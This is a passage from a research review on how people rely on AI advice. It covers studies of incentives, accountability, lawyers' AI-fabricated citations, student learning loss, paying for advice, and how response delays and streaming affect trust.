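If people defer because thinking isn't worth the trouble, then higher stakes should make them think more. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a rule. A person who can either accept the AI's answer or work out her own will accept when

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

where P(AI) is the chance that the AI is right, P(H) is the chance that she would be right alone, λ is the cost of the effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one costs 10 cents, and she would pay 2 cents to avoid the effort. She'll accept the AI's answer even if she'd be up to 10 percentage points more accurate by herself. If the stakes were ten times higher, the gap would shrink to one point.

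In Shaw and Nave's Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The table compares all three of their experiments using d′, a measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, calculated from the rates at which participants followed the AI after consulting it.

| Experiment | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | d′ |
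|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 |
| Study 2, no timer | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 |

Reward and feedback made people much more likely to reject wrong answers and slightly more likely to accept right ones. Their general tendency to accept answers barely changed (c went from about −1.0 to −0.8), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even with reward and feedback, wrong AI answers lowered the share of puzzles participants solved to 45.5%, from 64.2% without AI.

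It's hard to say whether the money or the feedback was responsible, because the same participants got both. Feedback would have shown them quickly that this chatbot made mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues offered money without feedback, which raised the share of right answers among people with AI by only 6 or 7 percentage points. Even that gain may not reflect better judgment, because people with money at stake asked the AI for advice less often. When nearly all the advice is wrong, using less of it improves accuracy even if people can't tell good advice from bad.

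The kind of question probably matters too. Someone who suspects that the ball doesn't cost 10 cents can check by adding up the prices, but effort won't help someone remember a pet in a film they haven't seen.

*Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) reports an experiment on a task where extra effort could do little to help. In it, 85 online workers tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI that gave the wrong answer on half of the reviews. Some workers got a flat fee, while others started with a bonus and lost part of it for every mistake. A mistake cost 80 cents out of a possible $2 on some reviews and 10 cents out of $1 on others.

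Workers with 80 cents at risk switched to the AI's answer more often when they had been wrong and it was right, and they kept their own right answers about as often as workers on a flat fee. Workers with 10 cents at risk kept their right answers less often. Overall accuracy was 48% or 49% in every group, about what guessing would give, despite the paper's subtitle, *Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*. In a second experiment, which had 76 workers and used highlighted words as explanations, the benefit at high stakes was no longer statistically significant. The samples were small, and the researchers had to discard about three-quarters of submissions because people failed attention checks, seemed distracted or used AI to answer the survey.

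Holstein and colleagues tried paying people to think independently. They gave 180 participants five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs, each shown with an AI's suggestion and its confidence level. Participants could accept each suggestion or choose to solve the photograph themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. Another earned 3 pence per right answer, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve it. The last group also earned 3 pence per right answer, with a bonus of 6 pence for solving only on photographs where the AI wasn't confident.

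| Payment | Accepted AI's suggestion | Accuracy | Photographs finished | Chose to solve, then gave AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 | 17.3% |
| Bonus on every photograph | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 | 45.4% |
| Bonus when AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 | 31.8% |

Many people pressed "solve" and then entered the AI's answer just to collect the bonus, as some of them admitted, so the first column alone wrongly suggests that both bonuses nearly eliminated overreliance. Others presumably did the work and agreed with the AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. The researchers report the differences as statistically significant after weighting participants by the precision of their results, but an ordinary test on groups of 60 couldn't detect effects this small.

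The targeted bonus seemed to help on photographs that people tend to identify better than the AI, where accuracy was 57.3% with this bonus and 49.9% with no bonus. But it also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs finished gives about 15 right answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16 with no bonus, and 17 with the bonus on every photograph. An employer who cares more about output than errors might prefer to pay no bonus.

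### Holding people responsible

Many workers are held accountable for their mistakes. In the research behind *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, students and commercial pilots flew simulated flights with automated aids. Those who felt accountable for how they used the aids were more likely to check them and made fewer errors.

Careful people may simply feel more accountable, though. In the *Automation Bias* experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make pilots accountable, but performance didn't change significantly. Only the pilots who already felt accountable checked more. In a hiring experiment that BrainFacts describes, telling people they were responsible didn't help either, but giving them ratings on several factors instead of a single score did.

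Some evidence points the other way. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but not if the researchers had made them accountable.

Lawyers have a strong reason to check AI advice, since they answer to a judge for everything they file. Yet Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that they keep submitting cases that an AI invented, despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that one Illinois firm and its partner had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that found the fakes. According to UIC Law Library's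 *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, researchers logged more than 220 federal cases in the first three months of 2026.

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts the American decisions in it that involve a lawyer: 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by October 10. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI in those years, so the error rate could have fallen while the number of cases rose. Opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fakes, because courts now make the side that filed them pay for the time it takes to expose them.

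Even so, these filings are hard to explain as a sensible decision to save effort. Looking up a case takes about a minute, or $5 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. That minute is worth spending to avoid a possible bill of $59,500 if there is more than about one chance in 12,000 that the case is fake and someone will notice. Lawyers who skip the check have probably never considered that the case might not exist, and a larger fine can't change the behavior of someone who doesn't think it applies to them. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention. Such a fine would work mainly by publicizing the danger.

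### Students and skipped practice

Relying on AI can harm students even when its answers are right, because they are meant to do the homework themselves. Surveys of American high school students show little change in self-reported cheating since ChatGPT appeared, but students may not answer honestly. In an earlier study of 70 undergraduates by Sina Rismanchian and co-authors, more than half of those who had clearly used AI in a worrying way denied it.

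*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked at behavior instead, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, covering 3.2 million attempts at problems. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but the platform's graph problems require them to read a plot and move things around on the screen. If students were using AI to skip work, they should have sped up on word problems but not on graph problems.

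In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9% among college students and 31.3% among high school students. It fell by 9.0% in middle school and didn't measurably change in fifth grade, where children have less freedom to use AI on their own. The researchers averaged the logarithms of the times, so copying one problem in seven would be enough to produce the college figure if copying takes a tenth of the usual time. The figure therefore doesn't mean that every college student worked a quarter less.

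On a college placement test that uses the same platform, unsupervised students sped up on word problems by 11.6% relative to graph problems, while supervised students showed no such change. Supervision's effect is unsurprising, since taking away access to AI is about the strongest form of friction. But the contrast makes it unlikely that students had simply become faster at word problems.

Students also seemed to know less. On supervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students could ask an AI. The supervised result is based on only 6,698 answers, and its margin of error runs from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. The researchers, most of whom work for the company that owns ALEKS, couldn't see who used AI. The data on practice and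 on tests also came from different groups of students.

Randomized experiments make it more plausible that AI caused the loss. Rismanchian and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and co-authors with about 1,000 high school students. Students who could use GPT-4 freely while practicing mathematics did 48% better than the others during practice but 17% worse on an exam without it. In three experiments by Liu and co-authors, people who had used AI for mathematics or reading also gave up more easily when they later had to work without it.

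Measures of calibrated reliance don't capture this kind of loss. A student who copies every correct AI answer and rejects every wrong one gets a perfect score, but may still be unable to solve the problems in an exam. The same could happen at work. Shaw and Nave mention research on doctors who used AI during endoscopies, which suggests that repeatedly deferring to AI can make them worse at diagnosis without it.

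## Whether paying for advice makes people follow it

If people defer to chatbots partly because the answers are free, charging for them should change how much people defer. Most research on paying for advice involves human advisors, and it generally finds that people follow advice more when they have paid for it.

Suppose two people get the same answer to a tax question, one from an accountant who charged her $200 and the other from a neighbor for free. If the one who paid follows the answer more closely, she may not want to waste the money. Economists call this the sunk cost effect, in which money already spent influences a decision it should no longer affect. She may also take the price as a sign of quality. Or she may have hired an accountant because she was less sure of her own answer, and would have followed free advice just as closely. Researchers call this last explanation selection.

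The reason people give more weight to paid advice matters for calibration. People who are unsure of their own answers should lean on advice more, and a high price can be a fair sign of quality if better advisors charge more. The sunk cost effect has no such justification, though it could still happen to help if people would otherwise give the advice too little weight.

Experimenters can separate these explanations. If they charge everyone, the people who pay include those who don't need help. If they also tell participants exactly how good the advice is, participants can't learn anything more about its quality from the price.

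### Gino's history quizzes

In Gino's first experiment, 73 students gave dates for two sets of 15 historical events. Advice was free for one set and cost $4 for the other. Sixty-nine students took the free advice and 41 bought the other advice, although a buyer would have needed ten more right answers out of 15 to earn back the $4. On average, students gave the paid advice a weight of 0.72 and the free advice a weight of 0.46.

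The gap doesn't seem to come from which students chose to buy advice. Before seeing any advice, students had also given a range of years for each event, and buyers' ranges were about as wide as non-buyers', which suggests the two groups were similarly confident. Buyers gave free advice a weight of only about 0.4, so they didn't rely heavily on advice in general.

In the second experiment, all 88 participants had to receive advice on both sets of questions and pay $4 for the advice on one set. They gave paid advice an average weight of 0.62 and free advice an average weight of 0.42. Everyone paid the same total, and Gino told them that all the advice came from the same pool of earlier participants, so the only difference was which set the fee was for.

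In the third experiment, Gino asked 168 people whether they wanted advice on ten questions, and told them that a coin toss would decide whether they had to pay for it. The price was $1 for half of them and $2 for the rest. Eighty people said they wanted the advice.

| Price if the toss went against them | Weight when free | Weight when paid |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.38 (21 people) | 0.51 (23 people) |
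| $2 | 0.47 (13 people) | 0.65 (23 people) |

Everyone in a given row had asked for the advice and seen the same price, and the coin toss alone decided who paid. So neither selection nor people taking the price as a sign of quality can explain the difference between those who paid and those who didn't.

Gino also argued that sunk cost was at work because, among people who paid, the weight given to the advice rose from 0.51 at $1 to 0.65 at $2, and a bigger payment should have a bigger effect. That evidence is weaker, because the weight also rose among people who got the advice free. People willing to risk a $2 charge may have needed the advice more, or the higher price may have made it look better. Paying added 0.13 to the weight at $1 and 0.18 at $2, and that 0.05 difference could easily be chance.

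Participants also rated how accurate each piece of advice seemed. These ratings had almost no relation to how much they used the advice, which Gino took as further evidence that they weren't treating price as a sign of quality. But people would normally move further toward advice they think is accurate, so the ratings may have been a poor measure of how accurate participants thought the advice was.

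Paying probably didn't make the students' answers better. The advisors knew as much as the students did, so the best weight to give their advice was about 0.5. In the first experiment, students on average gave free advice almost that weight and paid advice too much. If everyone had used the average weights, the variance of their errors would have been about 0.50σ² with free advice and 0.60σ² with paid advice. In the second experiment, people gave slightly too little weight to free advice and slightly too much to paid advice, and expected accuracy differed little.

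The fee also led many people to decline the advice. If those who declined are counted as giving the advice a weight of zero, the average weight across all 73 students in the first experiment was 0.43 for free advice and 0.40 for paid advice. Charging for advice therefore increased its influence among the people who bought it, but not across the whole group.

These results also need independent support because Harvard Business School concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct, after investigating four of her papers published between 2012 and 2020. The investigation followed concerns raised by the researchers behind the blog Data Colada. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino has denied falsifying data.

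The 2008 paper was not one of the four. Many Co-Authors, a project that tracks where the data in Gino's papers came from, has an entry for it (*Living #136*), but Gino has not added any account of it there. She was the paper's only author, so no co-author can vouch for the data either.

### Paying for a clue

In *Information at a Cost*, Robalo and Sayag (2012) tested the same idea with information instead of advice. In each round, 166 students in Amsterdam faced a hidden state that they knew had a 40% chance of being Left and a 60% chance of being Right. They answered with a number from 0 to 100. The best answer was 20 for Left and 80 for Right, and students earned less the further their answer was from the best one.

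In about half of the rounds, students could see a ball drawn from an urn of five. The urn had one black ball if the state was Left and three if it was Right, so a black ball was evidence for Right and a white ball was evidence for Left. One group could see the ball for free, another could pay about 22 euro cents to see it, and a third had to pay that amount whether they looked or not. Everyone knew what the urn would contain in each state, so they couldn't learn anything from the price about how reliable the clue was.

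| | Average answer after a black ball | After a white ball | With no ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 74 | 44 | 58.5 |
| Free | 66.8 | 41.8 | 54.9 |
| Could buy | 71.2 | 38.0 | 56.2 |
| Had to pay | 71.4 | 35.3 | 56.0 |

Paying made students react more strongly to both colors. Selection can't explain this, because the group that had to pay reacted at least as strongly as the group that could choose. If only keen buyers reacted strongly, the effect would have been weaker in a group that also included everyone else.

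Robalo and Sayag found that students who had to pay for the information made no better use of it overall than those who got it free. The paying students' stronger reaction helped after a black ball but hurt after a white one. After a black ball, the average answer was 7 points short of the best one among students who saw the ball for free, and less than 3 points short among those who had to pay. After a white ball, the average answer was about 2 points too low in the free group and almost 9 points too low among those who had to pay.

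Only 36 students had to pay, and the effect was less certain for black balls than for white ones once the researchers adjusted for differences between students. A ball from an urn also isn't another person's opinion, so using it doesn't mean admitting that someone else knows better. But this is a cleaner test of the sunk cost explanation than a quiz where people have to guess how much the advisor knows, and the researchers had no connection to Gino's data.

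### How strong is the sunk cost effect?

Evidence for the sunk cost effect in other settings is mixed. In a 1985 experiment, Arkes and Blumer gave discounts to randomly chosen buyers of theater season tickets, and those buyers went to fewer plays. However, the lower price may have made the plays seem worse. In later field experiments with water disinfectant and mosquito nets, price had little or no effect on use.

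Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, ran a much larger test. They sold 1,806 people a ticket to a game in which players earned money by counting zeros. Buyers knew the possible prices in advance but learned only after buying whether they had paid 50 cents, $1.50 or $2.50, so they could not judge the game's quality by its price. People who paid $2 more played only 1.1 minutes longer on average, in a game that lasted about 14 minutes, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

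The same researchers also changed how long people had to wait before skipping advertisements on YouTube. Time spent on an advertisement is a sunk cost too, but having to wait longer didn't make people watch more of the video overall, and more of them left before it started.

The effects in the advice experiments look much larger than the effect in the ticket experiment, where the extra playing time was about 8%. In Gino's experiments, paying for advice raised the weight people gave it by between a third and a little over a half. In Robalo and Sayag's, students who had to pay to see a ball moved further from the answer they usually gave without seeing one than students who saw it free, by about 30% after a black ball and almost 60% after a white one.

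One possible reason is that following advice takes no extra work, whereas getting more out of the ticket meant counting more zeros. A mild wish not to waste money might be enough to make someone change a number on a form but not to keep them at a boring task. The advice experiments were also small, and small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

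### Advisors who earn a lot

A high price could also put people off an advisor. In *Ignoring Good Advice*, Ronayne and Sgroi (2018) had 1,503 online workers guess ten coin tosses and answer ten visual reasoning questions. For each task, the workers then saw their own score beside that of an earlier participant, who had got seven coin tosses or nine reasoning questions right. They chose whose answers to submit for a possible bonus.

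When the other person's score was higher, workers still kept their own answers about 25% of the time. If they learned that this person had earned $100 instead of 50 cents, they became 5.5 percentage points less likely to switch. Workers already knew both scores, so the pay couldn't signal quality. The researchers provided the money, so workers had no spending of their own to justify. Ronayne and Sgroi think envy was partly responsible. When both people could earn the same bonus, more envious workers were more likely to switch to the better score, but that tendency disappeared when the other person got $100.

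This experiment sometimes applies to advice that people buy, such as when a client resents a consultant's fee, but it doesn't contradict the paid-advice effect. It is also unclear whether people could envy a chatbot, or the company that runs it, in the same way.

The same paper also found that workers most prone to sunk cost reasoning, according to a questionnaire, were less likely than the least prone to switch to the better answers. The estimated gap was 21 percentage points for coin tosses and 16 for reasoning questions. People had already put effort into their own answers, and some apparently didn't want to waste it. That effort may therefore counteract the effect of paying for advice. People who go straight to a chatbot haven't spent that effort, so they have less reason to resist its answer, even when it's free.

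### What people will pay for an algorithm's forecast

In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) showed 311 students in Osaka charts of stock prices over a year and asked them to forecast each price 30 days later. The students then had a chance to buy forecasts before trying again. Depending on the group, these came from a machine-learning algorithm, professional analysts or other students. The analyst and student forecasts were averages of about 200 people's forecasts.

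Each participant named the most they would pay for a forecast, from 0 to 10 points, and the computer then drew a random price for each participant. If the price was no higher than their limit, they got the forecast and paid that price, not their limit. Participants therefore had reason to name their true limit, since a higher one risked a purchase at a price they thought was too much and a lower one risked missing a price they would have accepted. A perfect forecast earned 20 points, and each percentage point of error reduced that by one point.

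| Source of advice | Average limit | Weight after buying | Gain in forecasting score | Gain after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.97 | about 0.8 | 0.07 | −3.08 |
| Analysts | 4.21 | about 0.8 | 0.94 | −2.17 |
| Students | 3.02 | 0.57 | 1.21 | −1.43 |

Participants offered the most for the algorithm's forecasts, which were the worst of the three, although the difference between their offers for the algorithm and the analysts was only marginally significant. On stocks where they didn't get the algorithm's forecast, they improved by about 0.5 points on their second try, so buying it may have made them do worse. To avoid losing points on average, they should have offered nothing for the algorithm, at most 1.9 for the analysts and at most 1.1 for the students.

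People who offered more for a forecast didn't give it more weight once they had it. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the people willing to pay most are those who most need help, since they should also rely on the advice most. But a second experiment made the findings less clear.

The study had 201 participants, who first had to earn the money they would spend on advice. After each of 20 rounds, they saw how accurate the advice had been and whether buying it would have paid off, even if they hadn't bought it. This time, people who offered more for the algorithm's forecasts gave them more weight. Each extra point they were willing to pay was associated with an increase in weight of about 0.03 to 0.06. There was no such link for the analysts' forecasts. People also gave the analysts' forecasts more weight than the algorithm's, with averages of 0.71 to 0.77 compared with 0.59 to 0.62.

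People offered less for advice as they gained experience, but they still offered too much. They adjusted the most they would pay for the algorithm's advice according to whether it had improved their forecasts, and gave little weight to whether the improvement was worth the price. Their own forecasts improved by about two points between the first and second halves of the experiment, which left less room for the advice to help. By the last ten rounds, the algorithm's advice no longer measurably improved their forecasts, and people were still losing points by buying it.

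The researchers suspected that the long, impressive descriptions of the algorithm and the analysts in the first experiment had inflated people's offers. In the second experiment, they showed some participants only the words "algorithm" or "human expert", but this made no clear difference to the offers.

Neither experiment gave anyone the advice for free, so they can't show whether paying increased its weight. Payment may not explain why a weight of 0.8 is about twice the 0.39 usually found with human advisors, because the average of 200 forecasts deserves more weight than one stranger's guess, and participants saw only forecasts they had been willing to buy. The random prices could be used to test for a sunk cost effect. A participant with a limit of 6 points might pay 5.8 for one forecast and 0.3 for the next. If sunk cost matters, she should give more weight to the expensive one, even though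 both come from the same source. Hanaki and colleagues instead compared how much people used the advice with their limits, which reflect how much they valued it, not how much they spent.

### Subscriptions and message limits

The Bank of America Institute estimated that about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February 2026 (New England Public Media, 2026), though many workplaces and universities also buy access.

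No published experiment seems to have given people the same chatbot answers at different prices and measured how readily they followed them. Researchers have mostly studied what influences people's willingness to pay. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants bid for weekly subscriptions to chatbots they had just talked to, under a rule much like the one in the Osaka experiments. Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, gave players free advice on running a lemonade stand and then asked what they would pay to keep it. Players offered more for AI advice that had come with explanations. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026), in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, ran four experiments with 1,063 people on how they choose between free, paid and advertising-supported plans. These studies don't show whether paying users are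 more likely to believe a wrong answer.

Surveys can't settle whether paying for advice makes people follow it, either. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that students who paid for AI were more than twice as likely as other AI users to turn to it instead of Wikipedia or Google. They may have wanted to get their money's worth, but heavy users also have more reason to subscribe. Paying students could also use GPT-4, which was much better than the free model at the time. Money probably affected who subscribed too, since 40% of AI users without financial aid paid, compared with 20% of those with aid.

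A monthly subscription may have a weaker sunk cost effect than the fees in the experiments. Robalo and Sayag offered information in only half of the rounds because they worried that students who expected to pay every time would write off the whole cost at the start. Subscribers can do the same. Someone who pays $20 a month and asks 300 questions spends about 7 cents on each answer, and may have paid weeks ago. A subscriber who wants her money's worth can ask more questions without trusting any one answer more. A charge for each answer would be closer to what the experiments tested.

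Subscribers have better grounds for treating price as a sign of quality, because paid plans often include stronger models. Relying more on a paid model is good calibration when the model is better, but it is a mistake if the subscriber is paying for something else, such as higher usage limits, or asking about a subject on which the paid model is no more accurate than the free one. The Osaka experiments show that the value people place on advice can be a poor guide to its accuracy.

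Limits on free use resemble payment because a person with three messages left gives one up by asking a question. The closest evidence comes from *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), an experiment in which people responded more to an algorithm's advice when they saw it only at selected times than when they saw it constantly. The researchers suggest that people value scarce advice more and get used to constant advice. However, the algorithm tended to give advice when its prediction was more accurate than the person's own first prediction, so people may have responded more because the advice was more useful.

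A message limit works differently because users decide which questions to ask. They would probably save their messages for questions that are important or hard to answer alone. They might then accept a larger share of the answers, even if the limit didn't change how they judged any given one. To test whether the limit changes how users judge answers, researchers would have to choose the questions themselves.

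### Can a price help people reject wrong answers?

Like any friction that is the same for every answer, a fee can help people tell good answers from bad ones only if it makes them examine the answers more closely. Robalo and Sayag consider whether paying makes people think harder or more attentively. But paying made their students react more strongly to the ball even when they were already overreacting to it, which more careful reasoning shouldn't do.

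Giving all advice more weight can still be useful when people ignore too much of it. If a fee made people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled a third more likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, they would correct about two more mistakes in every hundred cases and be misled about once more. An increase of a third is roughly the smallest effect in Gino's experiments. People would do slightly better overall but be no better at spotting errors, and the gain might be worth less than the fee.

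People who already accept most of what a chatbot tells them have less to gain from paying for it. Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers even though the answers were free. If a fee made people like them follow advice more, as it did in the history quizzes, they could accept even more wrong answers and few additional right ones. A fee might also stop some people from asking, so they would get neither the wrong answers nor the right ones.

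Gino's coin toss would be a good way to test this with a chatbot. Researchers could offer people the chatbot's answers to a fixed set of questions, with some errors planted. After everyone had agreed to the price, the researchers would toss a coin to determine who paid. They would then need to count separately how often people followed right and wrong answers.

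## What a slower answer signals, and whether it gives time to think

People may take a long wait as a sign of quality, much as they do a high price. But a wait also gives them time to work out their own answer.

Say a woman asks a chatbot how much she would save by refinancing her mortgage, and 20 seconds pass before the first word appears. She might assume that the chatbot is working hard on her question, even if the cause of the delay is a busy server. She would then trust the answer more and be more likely to accept it, whether it's right or wrong. Or she might use the 20 seconds to make a rough estimate, which would help her notice if the chatbot's figure is far off.

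The effort heuristic is the habit of judging something's quality by how much work seems to have gone into it. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, describe a 2004 experiment by Kruger and co-authors in which people judged two paintings by the same artist. Participants gave a higher rating to whichever painting the researchers said had taken 18 hours rather than 4.

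### Two, nine and twenty seconds

Chatbots also seem to benefit a little from pausing before they answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues had 240 American adults who regularly used AI do three short tasks with help from GPT-4o. Some participants wrote new material, such as a slogan, while others gave advice, such as what a colleague's decision memo was missing. The first word of every answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the participant's group. The rest of the text appeared at the same speed for everyone.

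On a scale from 1 to 7, people who waited 2 seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 on average, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They rated usefulness at 6.19 after 2 seconds and 6.44 after 9, and the 20-second group didn't clearly differ from either. Both effects are small. Partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation that delay accounts for once task type is set aside, was 0.037 for thoughtfulness and 0.032 for usefulness. Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings, which made it more likely that at least one would differ by chance. After a standard correction for this, the thoughtfulness result is only just statistically significant and the usefulness result no longer is.

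Ratings of how much people trusted the information didn't change with delay, and neither did anything in the logs, such as how many prompts people sent or how often they copied text. With about 80 people at each delay, though, the researchers could easily have missed a drop of less than about one prompt per person.

Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. They were wrong about the cause, because the system held back GPT-4o's text until the set time had passed. Another 63 said the delay made little or no difference, and about one in seven suspected a technical problem.

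Tan and colleagues measured impressions, and their tasks had no correct answers, so their results can't show whether a longer wait makes people accept more errors or catch more of them.

### When slowness counts against a machine

Other researchers have found that people think less of a slow machine. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people talk aloud with nine characters in virtual reality, including a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist. The characters replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays lowered ratings of competence (partial eta squared = 0.065) and made people less willing to talk to the character again. Of the 54 people, 33 named a character that had taken 6.5 seconds as their least favorite.

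Having the character say something like "Hmm, let's see" while touching its chin made the wait feel shorter, but didn't clearly make the character seem more competent.

In one of seven studies by Efendić and colleagues, 486 participants imagined being sales officers and read forecasts from either a colleague or a statistical algorithm. They learned that some forecasts had come immediately and others after a long pause. On a 7-point scale, participants rated the colleague's slow forecasts as much more accurate than the fast ones (4.85 against 3.34), but the algorithm's slow forecasts as slightly less accurate than its fast ones (4.69 against 4.91).

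The penalty for slow algorithms grew with experience. When 236 people each read twelve football predictions from an algorithm that was always fast or always slow, the gap in perceived quality widened from 0.44 points on the first prediction to 0.78 on the last. In a later study, 200 people chose three predictions to bet on, with 5 pence for each that came true. They chose fast predictions 63.5% of the time. The researchers had assigned the response times at random, so the fast predictions were no more likely to be right.

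The length of the delays can't explain why these results differ from Tan and colleagues'. The slowest virtual characters replied sooner than the chatbot did in the 9-second group, and the slow football predictions supposedly took 11 to 13 seconds, which is between the two longer chatbot delays.

How hard people expect the task to be probably matters more. In the sales study, 81% of participants thought forecasting was difficult for a person, while 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. They took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but didn't think an algorithm's effort made its forecasts better. In two further experiments, Efendić and colleagues varied the difficulty by telling participants that the forecaster had either nine or ten pieces of information or only one or two. Averaged over both kinds of forecaster, people thought slow answers were more accurate when the forecast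 was hard. But slowness still helped human forecasters more than algorithms, for which speed made no clear difference overall. Criticizing a memo may seem like hard work even for a computer, which could explain why a pause helped the chatbot. Tan and colleagues asked participants how demanding they found the tasks, but not how hard they thought the tasks were for the AI.

Speech also has stricter timing than text. People in conversation usually reply in under a second, and a silence of more than about four seconds suggests that something has gone wrong. Maslych and colleagues' competence question asked whether the character was "reliable, competent, and interactive", so a slow character could score lower just for being less interactive.

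The wording of the questions may also explain some of the conflict. Someone can find a slow answer more thoughtful without thinking it's more likely to be right, and Tan and colleagues found a difference in perceived thoughtfulness but none in trust.

*The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion* (Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues, 2023) reports a result that none of this explains. In a laboratory experiment, 116 students could earn money by using advice well. They were less reluctant to use the AI's advice when the AI took longer to respond, both on tasks that called for quick intuition and on ones that called for careful thought. Efendić and colleagues also found a contrary result in an extra study, where people rated an algorithm "of average expertise" as more accurate when it was slow. It would be risky to assume, without testing, that a delay will raise or lower trust in a new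 product.

### Watching the answer appear

Chatbots usually "stream" their answers, showing the text as the model produces it. Streaming may affect people's judgments more than the length of the wait does.

The evidence comes from compar:IA, a website run by the French Ministry of Culture, where visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. From March 2026, if a model had already answered the same opening question, the site decided at random whether to stream a new answer or show a stored one all at once. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways. Excluding ties, these texts won 57% of their votes when streamed and 29% when shown all at once. Voters were also more likely to call them superficial, incomplete or incorrect when they appeared all at once. Because the words were identical, the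 difference can't come from voters' ability to tell good answers from bad.

Busy servers sometimes delayed streamed answers for reasons unrelated to the question. Across 324,029 conversations, these slower answers won no more often than usual. The data rule out an increase in win rate of more than about 1.4 percentage points when the wait doubles.

Chen and colleagues connect this to the "labor illusion", which Buell and Norton demonstrated in 2011 with simulated travel and dating websites. People valued the same search results more if they had watched a display of the search in progress. Searching more sites didn't increase this effect, and people tended to value the service less as the wait grew from 10 to 60 seconds. Streaming may work in the same way, by making the model look as if it is working on the answer, or it may just hold people's attention better than a block of text. The votes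 can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether people would have acted on the answer they preferred.

Each doubling of the wait for the first answers lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of about 22%. Some of Tan and colleagues' participants described the same reaction, including one who packed as much as possible into each prompt to avoid sending another. Asking a follow-up question is one of the easiest ways to challenge a doubtful answer, so slow responses might lead people to check less.

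### Using the wait to think

The best early evidence that a delay can improve judgment comes from *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019). People did simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm that responded either quickly or slowly. When the advice came slowly, they followed good algorithms more and bad ones "somewhat less". If they had merely taken slowness as a sign of effort, they should have followed both more. In interviews, people said they often used the wait to reflect on their own estimate and compare their method with the algorithm's. However, users of current chatbots need to spot the occasional wrong answer from a good algorithm, which is different from recognizing that an algorithm is generally bad.

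Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, instead gave people more time after they had seen the AI's answer. Their 47 participants predicted whether students would pass a class, using the AI's prediction and facts such as past failures and absences. The researchers said the AI was 85% accurate, but they reversed a correct prediction for eight of the 36 students. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and couldn't move on early.

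With 10 seconds, people rejected 48% of the reversed predictions, and with 25 seconds they rejected 67%. They rejected about 10% of the other predictions however long they had, so extra time didn't make them more suspicious in general. But about a quarter of those other predictions were also wrong, and extra time did little to help people spot them. It seems to have helped only where people already knew enough to see the mistake. The researchers' estimate of the trend implies that the rejection rate for reversed predictions rose by 15 percentage points between 10 and 25 seconds, but the plausible range is about 2 to 27 points.

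In a second experiment, with 479 people, the researchers tried giving more time where it should help most. One group got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Another group got the same times and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high.

| Group | Accuracy on all students | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, always 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
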